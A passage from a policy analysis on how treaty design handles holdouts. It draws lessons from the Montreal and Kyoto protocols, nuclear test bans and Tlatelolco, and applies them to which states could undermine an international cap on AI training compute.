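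Outsiders can also damage an agreement by taking over the activity that members give up. If a treaty makes production more expensive in member states, some of it moves abroad. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls this trade leakage and blames it for some of the American reluctance to join the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. If outsiders cancel out a third of each member's restraint, b falls from 3 to 2 and the smallest workable group rises from four to five. If they cancel out nine-tenths, even in a group of 19, each member would get a benefit of only 5.7 for a cost of 10.

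When one state stops nuclear testing, the testing hardly shifts to other countries. The Soviet Union's halt to atmospheric tests did not lead France to carry out more. The 1963 treaty could therefore survive its holdouts more easily than a treaty on something that companies can move to another country.

### Does breadth come at the expense of depth?

Drafters can attract more members by asking for less. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that treaties that start with a few committed states tend to end up demanding more than those that start with many.

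Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the argument with eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. The members vote on one limit for everybody, and the result is the limit that the middle member prefers. If all eleven join, that is the sixth state's preferred limit, but if only the five keenest join, it is the third state's, which is much stricter.

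Gilligan objects that this depends on every member adopting the same limit. Two states that care about a shared lake can keep their own limits and bring in a third that cares less by giving it a looser one, as long as that limit is below what the third would otherwise emit.

In his own model, one state proposes a limit for each of the others, and bargaining continues until every invited state accepts. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit without an agreement and a fifth would emit 2.

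| Agreement | Proposing state | Each of the three other keen states | Reluctant state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| The four keen states only | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| All five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

When the agreement includes the reluctant state, three of the others cut much more because they now get something in return. The proposer takes a little of the gain. Total emissions are more than a third lower than under the agreement among four.

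This is a good answer to the claim that reluctant members must weaken a treaty, but it does not explain how to get them to join. In Gilligan's example, the reluctant state would be slightly better off outside, where it would still benefit from the other four's cuts. It joins only because he assumes that nothing takes effect until every invited state has agreed. He acknowledges this limitation, which is serious for a treaty that has holdouts.

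Uniform test bans have spread widely while ceilings, which could give each state its own number, have not, but this contradicts him less than it first seems to. The 1963 ban required little of most states. The 2017 prohibition treaty is just as uniform but requires a great deal of nuclear-armed states, and none of them has joined. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would predict both outcomes.

Arsenal ceilings fail to spread because a government that accepts a lower limit on warheads than its rival has to worry about its security and status. Gilligan's model leaves out these concerns. Its states want the others to emit less, but they do not mind being ranked below them. Separate limits make a broad agreement possible only if states can accept the differences between them.

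They also take longer to negotiate. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier compare a single agreement open to all states with a series of two-state deals. The single agreement wastes incentives because it offers the same terms to states that would have joined for less. Separate deals fit each state better but take more work to negotiate.

Evidence from other treaties does not support a simple rule about whether demanding terms deter states from joining. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue that depth has several dimensions, so a treaty can be demanding in one respect and easy to join in another. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov expect the trade-off between breadth and depth to appear when a large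 group first negotiates a trade agreement and to disappear in later deals.

### Counting ratifications

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that almost all environmental treaties need a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect. Arms control treaties usually have such a rule too, but the rules vary widely.

| Treaty | Entry rule | Time from adoption or signing to entry into force |
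|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three named states | Two months |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) | All eligible states in Latin America and several conditions on outside powers, which each signatory can waive for itself | 14 months for the first state; 35 years for all |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three named states and 40 others | 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption | 15 months |
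| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states | Four years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 ratifications, including industrialised states with 55 percent of that group's emissions | Seven years |

If a treaty takes effect after a set number of ratifications, regardless of which states ratify, no single state can veto it. This rule works well against states that withhold ratification to block a treaty or bargain over it, because other states can replace them. For example, the agreement on marine life in international waters took effect in January 2026 after 60 ratifications, as the University of Sydney's *too many cooks spoil the treaty* (2026) reports.

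A treaty that takes effect after 60 ratifications may do so without the states that matter. It does nothing to stop a state that wants to stay out and carry on, and it can bind careful states while their rivals remain free. The Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced this risk by requiring the three depositary governments to ratify before it took effect. But requiring a particular state's ratification gives that state a veto, so this is safe only when there is little doubt that it will ratify. Koplow observes that if the 1963 treaty had required the same 44 states as the comprehensive ban, France, China, North Korea, Vietnam and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would still be keeping it out of force.

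### Counting shares of the problem

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under *Article 16*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), it needed at least eleven ratifications from parties representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. It took effect on the earliest possible date, 1 January 1989. According to Gilligan, its 29 founding states and the European Community accounted for 82 percent of consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals involved.

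A weighted rule reassures large states that the treaty can't enter into force without their main competitors just because many small states have joined. It names no state, so none can complain of being singled out, as India did in 1996. It needs a base year and a quantity that governments can measure and agree on.

The rule can still give one state a veto by accident. The United States produced 36 percent of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold, and Russia 17 percent. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, Russia could block it alone, because the remaining states had 64 percent of those emissions with Russia but only 47 percent without it. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

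The American withdrawal also improved other states' bargaining position. Canada and Japan would ratify only if they received generous credit for forests and other natural carbon stores, and Barrett concludes that this raised participation by weakening the treaty. The 55 percent threshold allowed for some refusals, but with the largest emitter gone, the treaty's supporters could no longer negotiate freely with everyone else.

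### Letting each state waive the entry rule

The Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Its conditions for entry into force, set out in Article 28 of the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, are almost as demanding as the comprehensive test ban's. Every eligible state in the region must ratify. Outside powers with territories there must accept the ban for those territories, all nuclear powers must promise to respect it, and the members must conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

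However, each signatory may waive any or all of these conditions for itself, and the treaty then takes effect for that state without waiting for the rest. Once it was in force for eleven states, they could set up the agency that runs it. A state worried about a particular neighbour or nuclear power can keep the relevant condition and remain unbound until it is met.

The waiver was a compromise between Mexican and Brazilian negotiators, and it worked well for states that were ready to proceed. Koplow reports that the treaty was in force for about three-quarters of the eligible states within eight years, and according to *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*, it was in force for 23 states by January 1989. Without the waiver, the treaty would have bound nobody until Cuba joined in 2002.

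The waiver did much less to bring in the states that mattered most. Argentina and Brazil had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes. Argentina signed the treaty but did not ratify it, while Brazil and Chile ratified without using the waiver, so the treaty did not bind any of the three until 1994. By then Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian government and begun inspecting each other's nuclear facilities. The waiver kept the treaty in force until they accepted it, but their improved relations with each other better explain why they did.

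The treaty also protects cautious members against a later holdout. Once it is in force for the whole region, if a new nuclear power appears, members that did not waive the condition about nuclear powers can ask for a suspension, which lasts until the new power promises to respect the zone. In the model, this lets a member make its own restraint depend on the size of r.

Koplow wants to add a similar waiver to the comprehensive test ban through a second treaty. Each participating state could make the ban binding on itself at once, wait a year to see who else did so, or keep the original condition. A 1994 agreement set a precedent by rewriting the seabed mining rules of the Law of the Sea Convention before the convention took effect. Under the second treaty, the required states could no longer block the ban for everyone else, but any state that wanted to keep the option of testing would not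 be bound.

### Restricting trade with outsiders

Restricting trade with non-members makes staying out of a treaty less attractive. Entry rules decide when a treaty begins, but they do little to discourage staying out after that. Under the original text of UNEP's *Article 4*, members of the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. They also had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-members.

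In Barrett's model, trade bans on outsiders can make joining worthwhile. A state that joins gives up 10 and gets back 3 from its own restraint, a net loss of 7. If each member's trade ban costs an outsider 0.5, an outsider facing four members loses only 2 and stays out. With 15 members it loses 7.5, so it does better to join, and each new member adds to the losses of those still outside. Once all 20 states are in, a state that left would save 7 but lose 9.5.

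The other states no longer need to threaten to abandon their own restraint, a threat that was the least believable part of requiring everyone to join. A sensible design would let the treaty enter into force with any 15 members and rely on the trade ban to attract the other five. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol's trade rules began only after countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had joined.

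The members must also be willing to impose the ban. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was believable because the restrictions would have protected members from leakage, by stopping outsiders from taking over their markets. The threat was enough, and members did not have to carry it out. Negotiators had also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but experts judged that ban unworkable.

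The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications to take effect. Since 2000, it has also banned members from trading with non-members in listed chemicals that have some commercial uses but can also help make weapons. American chemical companies wanted the United States to ratify, partly to avoid losing customers. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

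Trade measures have less effect on states that trade little or badly want the forbidden weapon. North Korea has never joined the convention. Syria joined only in 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. Barrett adds that more severe punishments are usually less credible, and that states which regard the treaty as unfair may retaliate. Trade measures also require a traded good, so they can restrict AI chips but not nuclear explosions.

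### Paying states to join

Some states stay out because they would lose more by joining than they would gain. In the model, a state that gives up 30 by restraining itself and gets back 3 needs at least 27 in compensation to join. The other 19 states together gain 57 from its restraint, so they should be willing to pay that. They should not pay a state that gives up 70, because it would need 67, which is more than they gain.

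China and India were in roughly this position over ozone. Neither used much of the controlled chemicals in 1987, but both expected to need far more as their citizens bought refrigerators, and they refused to pay for substitutes that Western companies had developed. The original protocol already gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply. In London in June 1990, the members added a fund to cover compliance costs. It began with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007, according to Barrett.

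The fund and the trade ban worked together. Without the ban, more states could have held out for better terms, but the ban alone would have looked like a way of punishing poor countries for a problem that rich ones had caused. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* counts the protocol among the few environmental treaties that have succeeded.

The Montreal Protocol also had favourable conditions. Ozone loss harms every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of what the same rules would do where restraint is expensive or the main producers stand to lose.

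Inducements suit a state that is delaying in the hope of an offer, as Ukraine was in the early 1990s. They fail when the state wants something the others will not give, which is why Kennedy's offer of nuclear data did not win over de Gaulle. They can also encourage other states to hold out, as George Ball warned at the time. The Montreal fund limited this danger by paying the actual costs of compliance under common rules.

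Negotiators can also attract a state by giving it a generous limit. The Kyoto Protocol set Russia's ceiling at its 1990 emissions, although the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken it far below that level. In 2005 its emissions were still 29 percent below the ceiling, and it could sell the unused allowance to other countries. Such a limit attracts a member without requiring it to change anything. Ceilings allocated to individual states are especially open to this bargain, because the other governments give up nothing immediately by agreeing to a high number.

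### Starting with a small group

A few willing states can avoid most of these problems by going ahead without the others. They can agree on strict rules quickly and let other states join later. Large treaties have grown this way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, though Gilligan notes that its founders invited states widely and did not keep out protectionist ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without Japan, which joined in 1976, or France and China, which joined in 1992.

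Barrett's basic model gives little reason to expect a small agreement to grow. Once four states restrain themselves, a fifth does better by staying out, and that incentive does not change over time. But *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a small group can grow large if its members cooperate only partially, because this demands less of each member. The resulting broad agreements are shallower and do not last as long as narrow, deep ones.

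An agreement is more likely to grow when its early members give other countries more reason to join. Early members can develop cheaper substitutes, as chemical companies did for CFCs, or close their markets to outsiders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a different incentive, since each country that gave up the bomb made its neighbours less likely to want one.

Starting an agreement with a few states suits cases where the others are waiting to see whether it works, but it works poorly when a rival's absence makes restraint dangerous from the first day. The United States and the Soviet Union could begin with bilateral ceilings in 1972 because each was the other's main threat. A group that leaves out the state its members fear most has to set limits loose enough to keep them safe from that state, and may then have little to offer when it asks others to join.

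## Which states could defeat an AI compute agreement by staying out?

Either the United States or China could defeat an AI compute agreement alone. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and China is the only other country whose companies train models nearly as capable as the best. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could undermine a chip limit even if they trained no models, because other countries need their factories, machines and parts to make advanced chips.

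How many other states matter depends on the size of the limit. Roughly one to three states could carry out a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP today, but perhaps 40 to 60 could manage one of 10²⁴. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to which states matter. Russia can obstruct almost any nuclear agreement, but it has no company at the AI frontier and makes no advanced AI chips.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

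Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records give a fair idea of where they end up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, combines these records with estimates of Chinese production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving 18 percent for all other countries. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

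The world total is less certain. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts it at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. By September, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's data centre database held about 13.9 million, according to a copy published by Globaia (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that those sites account for 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 32 million. July figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply about 44 million. Growth explains only part of the spread. The calculations below use 32 million.

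American companies own even more of the chips than these shares suggest, because they also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. CoreWeave, another American company, owns the chips at one of the larger known sites in Europe, which is in southern Norway and holds about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

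It is hard to say which government controls such a site. Norway could pass a law that applies to it, and the United States could put pressure on its owner or refuse to license replacement chips. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue more generally in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's home country nor the country where it operates necessarily has control. An agreement that counted chips only by location would leave American companies free to build in non-member countries, while counting only by ownership would miss chips that companies from non-member countries operate on members' territory.

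China's holdings are the hardest to estimate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on European AI, gives China about 5 percent of the world total in H100-equivalents but 11.5 percent by electricity use. The second figure is higher because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Smuggling probably explains some of the gap between that 5 percent and the 10 percent in Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips, and its smuggling study found that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the computing power in China.

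These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips there (CNA, *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, 2026). A country that hosts data centres for foreign customers can therefore weaken an agreement even if it has no AI developers of its own.

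Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents out of 32 million. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana. That site now has 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, which is about half of Europe's estimated total. Either much of Europe's capacity is in small or unreported sites, or the 5 percent estimate is too high.

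The Gulf states started late but build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States as the most competitive places to build, mainly because projects there come online fastest. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or the equivalent, which is about 88,000 H100-equivalents for each country. India's government has arranged subsidised access to more than 38,000 AI processors of various kinds, but they belong to several companies and are spread over many sites.

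### Whose companies train large models

The United States produced 104 notable large language models in 2024 and 2025 and China produced 62, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data. South Korea came next with nine. The two countries' lead over the rest is even larger in computing power. Poleg finds in *Data Dashboard* that they account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

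A state doesn't need a large data centre at home to train a large model. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The institute rented the chips from Amazon. If an agreement had capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, the United States might have joined while the UAE stayed out. In that case, the run would have broken the cap only if the agreement covered the owners of chips as well as developers.

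Many governments now want "sovereign" AI, meaning systems under national control, but most still depend on American suppliers. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index by an American think tank, tracks more than 170 such projects. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment. Most of these states would find it hard to stay out of an agreement that the United States had joined and was willing to enforce through its companies, but they would have little reason to join if the United States stayed out.

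### States that control a step in chipmaking

The logic part of an AI chip, which does the arithmetic, is printed on a silicon wafer and then packaged with stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI tracks wafers, packaging and memory as the three critical components. The Taiwanese company TSMC provides the first two, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the memory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that almost all AI computing power flows through one company's factories in Taiwan.

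TSMC needs machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* shows that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Japanese companies supply other equipment and many of the chemicals. American companies design most of the chips and make much of the remaining machinery.

| State | What it contributes | What its absence from a chip limit would do |
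|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, equipment, most of the demand | Leave most of the world's AI chips outside the limit |
| Taiwan | Wafers and packaging | Let outsiders keep buying new chips almost at once |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Let outsiders keep building complete chips, including Chinese ones |
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet machines | Let outsiders build new factories, over several years |
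| Japan | Equipment and chemicals | Help outsiders equip and run factories |
| China | A separate domestic industry | Leave a growing supply that members could not cut off |

The Netherlands and Japan would probably not hold out against an agreement that Washington wanted. Both have already joined the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) gives these restrictions as a reason computing power is scarce there. Taiwan has even more reason to cooperate, since it depends on American support for its defence. Its difficulty in joining would be legal, because China and most other governments do not recognise it as a state. The 1963 test ban avoided this problem by having three depositaries, one of which accepted Taiwan's papers.

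China is the exception because it is building its own supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. This gap would reassure China's rivals in an unrestricted race, but much less if they had agreed to limit their own computing power. If Nvidia made the equivalent of ten million H100 chips in a year, 4 percent would be the equivalent of 400,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten weeks.

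### How many states could exceed a cap?

An H100 that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 10²¹ in a month, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1,000 H100s for a month. Each tenfold rise in the cap means a developer needs ten times as many chips to reach it. A developer who can wait three months needs a third as many.

The last column of the table estimates how many states have enough chips at a single site to exceed each cap within three months, whoever owns the chips. The ranges are rough judgements, since nobody publishes a full list of sites.

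| Run cap (FLOP) | H100s needed for one month | H100s needed for three months | States that could exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 330 | 40 to 60 |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 3,300 | 20 to 35 |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 33,000 | 8 to 20 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | 330,000 | 1 to 3 |

For a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the United States is the only state that could certainly defeat an agreement by staying out. Its largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could finish the run in three weeks. At least four other American sites have more than 750,000 each. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has roughly 100,000 and would need more than nine months. China could go faster by linking several sites, though this is technically harder. It has around two million H100-equivalents in total if Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling is right.

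Several smaller countries already have a site that could exceed 10²⁶. CoreWeave's Norwegian site could do it in about two months, and so could one in Melbourne, where Epoch AI estimates that 18,400 GB300 chips came into operation in August. Two months earlier, Phillips-Robins and colleagues had listed Australia among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Germany's publicly funded JUPITER supercomputer, with about 24,000 Nvidia processors, would take around four months. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could each do it in about five weeks if they installed all the chips that Washington authorised in 2025.

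Many more governments and universities could train a model that reaches a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Swiss public universities that developed Apertus, an open model released in 2025, used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. They used up to 4,096 of the more than 10,000 chips in a public supercomputer.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an analysis by Oxford researchers that found data centres for advanced AI in only 32 countries. More countries than that could probably exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because governments have bought many chips since then and the 330 H100s needed would fit in an ordinary university computing centre. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $10 million.

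Most governments could also afford a training run at the higher caps. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $175 million and one of 10²⁷ about $1.7 billion. The figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. But these prices are low enough that the main obstacle for a rich state is getting enough chips and people who know how to use them.

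The counts may be too high because data centres are not necessarily available for training. Most are busy serving customers, and a government that seized a foreign company's site might lose the engineers who run it. The counts may also miss some clusters. Globaia's *The Build-out* warns that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September data were in China because open sources reveal so little, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds.

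The number of chips a state needs also depends on training time and numerical precision. A state willing to wait a year needs a quarter as many chips as one that wants to finish in three months. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while the figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and about half as fast. A developer who could train reliably in 8 bits might do nearly twice as much training with the same chips.

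### Why the group grows

More states can exceed a fixed cap as chips become cheaper and more plentiful. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total computing power of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that continued and each country kept its share, every country would have ten times as much in a little under two years. The states that can exceed 10²⁶ today, perhaps 8 to 20 of them, could then exceed 10²⁷.

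The growth may be slowing, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the tenfold rise would take about two and a half years. With a fixed budget, lower prices alone would take about seven years to produce the same rise, since the performance that a dollar buys improves by 37 percent a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted by Tech Jack Solutions.

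Construction plans support the same conclusion. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of at least a gigawatt in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. With the latest chips, a gigawatt site would hold roughly 800,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. Companies will not build all of these projects, and electricity supply will limit some countries. Epoch AI (2025) calculates that 30 gigawatts would take about 5 percent of average electricity demand in the United States and 2.5 percent in China, but most countries could not spare nearly that much power.

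Better algorithms let a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP produce a more capable model, though the run still takes the same number of chips. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. An agreement meant to prevent the training of such models would have to lower its cap by a factor of more than 20, and many more states could exceed the new cap.

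In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat the largest Llama 3.1 model on most tests. Meta had released that model five months earlier and used more than eleven times as much compute to train it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips in under two months.

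The average rate may not apply to every developer. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the past gain came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. If so, countries with few chips benefit less than the eight-month figure suggests. Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year is even less suitable here, because it measures the price of using models rather than training them.

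In an open race, the leaders' chips and algorithms improve too, so a country that reaches 10²⁶ in 2029 may be far behind. Under a cap, members stay at a fixed limit while other states catch up. States too weak to matter when the agreement begins could therefore become dangerous holdouts a few years later, much as China's arsenal became more important while American and Russian ceilings fell.

### What governments have said about binding limits

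The United States has been the most openly opposed to global governance of AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration that about 60 other governments and organisations supported. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He rejected global governance of AI again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, although the United States endorsed the voluntary declaration agreed there. It limits other countries' access to chips through its own export controls, which it can change on its own.

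China has asked for more international governance but not for limits on computing power. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and complained that a few countries and companies held most of the key resources. The action plan China published at the same time gives the United Nations a central role and calls for countries to build computing infrastructure faster. A chip limit that froze present shares would repeat the problem of nuclear ceilings, because China would have to accept permanent second place while trying to catch up.

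The European Union has the strictest AI law of the major powers, but the law does not cap training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks. The developer must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce those risks, but may still train larger models. The Commission also wants to build "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The EU might accept a binding limit that applied equally to American and Chinese companies, but it is still trying to increase its share of computing power.

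India has favored wider access to AI over restrictions on it. In Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for shared governance and standards, and for making AI available to the Global South. His government concluded in guidelines published in November 2025 that India did not need a separate AI law. India refused the test ban in 1996 because it let countries with long testing records keep their advantage, and it could object to a compute cap on the same grounds if the cap took effect after American and Chinese companies had trained their largest models.

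The UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown their priorities mainly through investment. Both need American chips, so the United States has more influence over them than it ever had over India's nuclear programme. They could still benefit from staying out if companies in member states wanted somewhere to train models without a compute cap.

At the United Nations, developing countries have mostly asked for computing power, training and a say in the rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel can't prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against. Most of the 117 states in favour could not exceed even a fairly low compute cap today, so they would give up little by accepting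 one. They would be harder to persuade if the cap seemed likely to keep them from catching up.

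## Could many states join a cap on training runs?

Most states could join a cap on training runs without giving up anything they do now. Perhaps 8 to 20 states have a site that could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, so if the cap were set there, more than 170 others would be accepting a limit they can't yet reach. But a single capable state outside the cap could build a model that the members had promised not to build, and copies could spread anywhere.

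### Why joining is cheap and one outsider is costly

A cap on training runs needs only one number, so negotiators don't have to decide how much compute each country deserves. A state that joins ten years late accepts the same rule as the founders. The 1963 test ban spread quickly partly because it was just as simple and required little of most states.

The holdouts from the 1963 test ban could do only limited harm. A French or Chinese atmospheric test produced data that helped one country improve its own warheads, but that country still needed plutonium, factories and missiles to build the weapons. The superpowers could also keep testing underground.

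A training run produces a model, which is a computer file. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and, at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state outside the cap could keep a stronger model secret and use it for military planning or further AI research. If it published the model instead, it would lose most of its lead, but people in member states could use a model that their governments had agreed nobody should build. Members would have no equivalent of underground testing to help them keep up.

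How much damage one holdout does depends on what the cap is for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gets credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons even though four countries acquired them. They consider a single superintelligence built outside their agreement as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, a cap with one determined and capable holdout fails completely. If the aim is to give governments more time to adapt to AI, a cap that covers most developers is still useful.

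### What the proposals ask of members and outsiders

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and pay for the agreement's institutions. Other countries would join later, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) leaves it to the international community to persuade the holdouts. Several of the draft's deadlines run from its entry into force, but it has no rule for when it takes effect or how a third country joins. Scher and colleagues offer the text only as an example for governments to rework, but these are serious gaps in an agreement that aims for global membership.

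Later members would have little say. The Council could amend the agreement without them, whereas the 1963 test ban gives every member a vote on amendments. Any training run above 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the cap, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100s can reach that level in about a week, so a university in Delhi could need approval from Chinese inspectors to train a fairly small model.

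The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, because a cap on computing power is less effective if developers can do more with the same amount. Every member would have to assign a domestic agency to enforce these restrictions. A state that trains nothing near the cap would therefore take on more obligations than most members of the 1963 treaty did, since that treaty did not require them to admit inspectors or supervise scientists.

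Leaving would also be hard. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The two test bans require much shorter notice and let a departing state keep everything it has. MIRI's rule addresses the real danger that a country could build up its industry as a member and then leave. But a cautious government will consider these exit terms before it joins.

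Taiwan would not need to become a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accept inspections. This would avoid a dispute over whether Taiwan is a state.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less demanding, conditional treaty. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit models above it. Governments would pause a model's development only if an institute found the risk unacceptable. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined, but the proposal also lacks a rule for entry into force.

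This treaty is easier to accept than a ban because a developer that passed the audits could keep training larger models. But Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to examine the most sensitive parts of a model only if the developer is in its own country. Washington would then have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model, and Beijing would have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) also favours a conditional pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman thinks each country needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained, but doesn't need to trust it.

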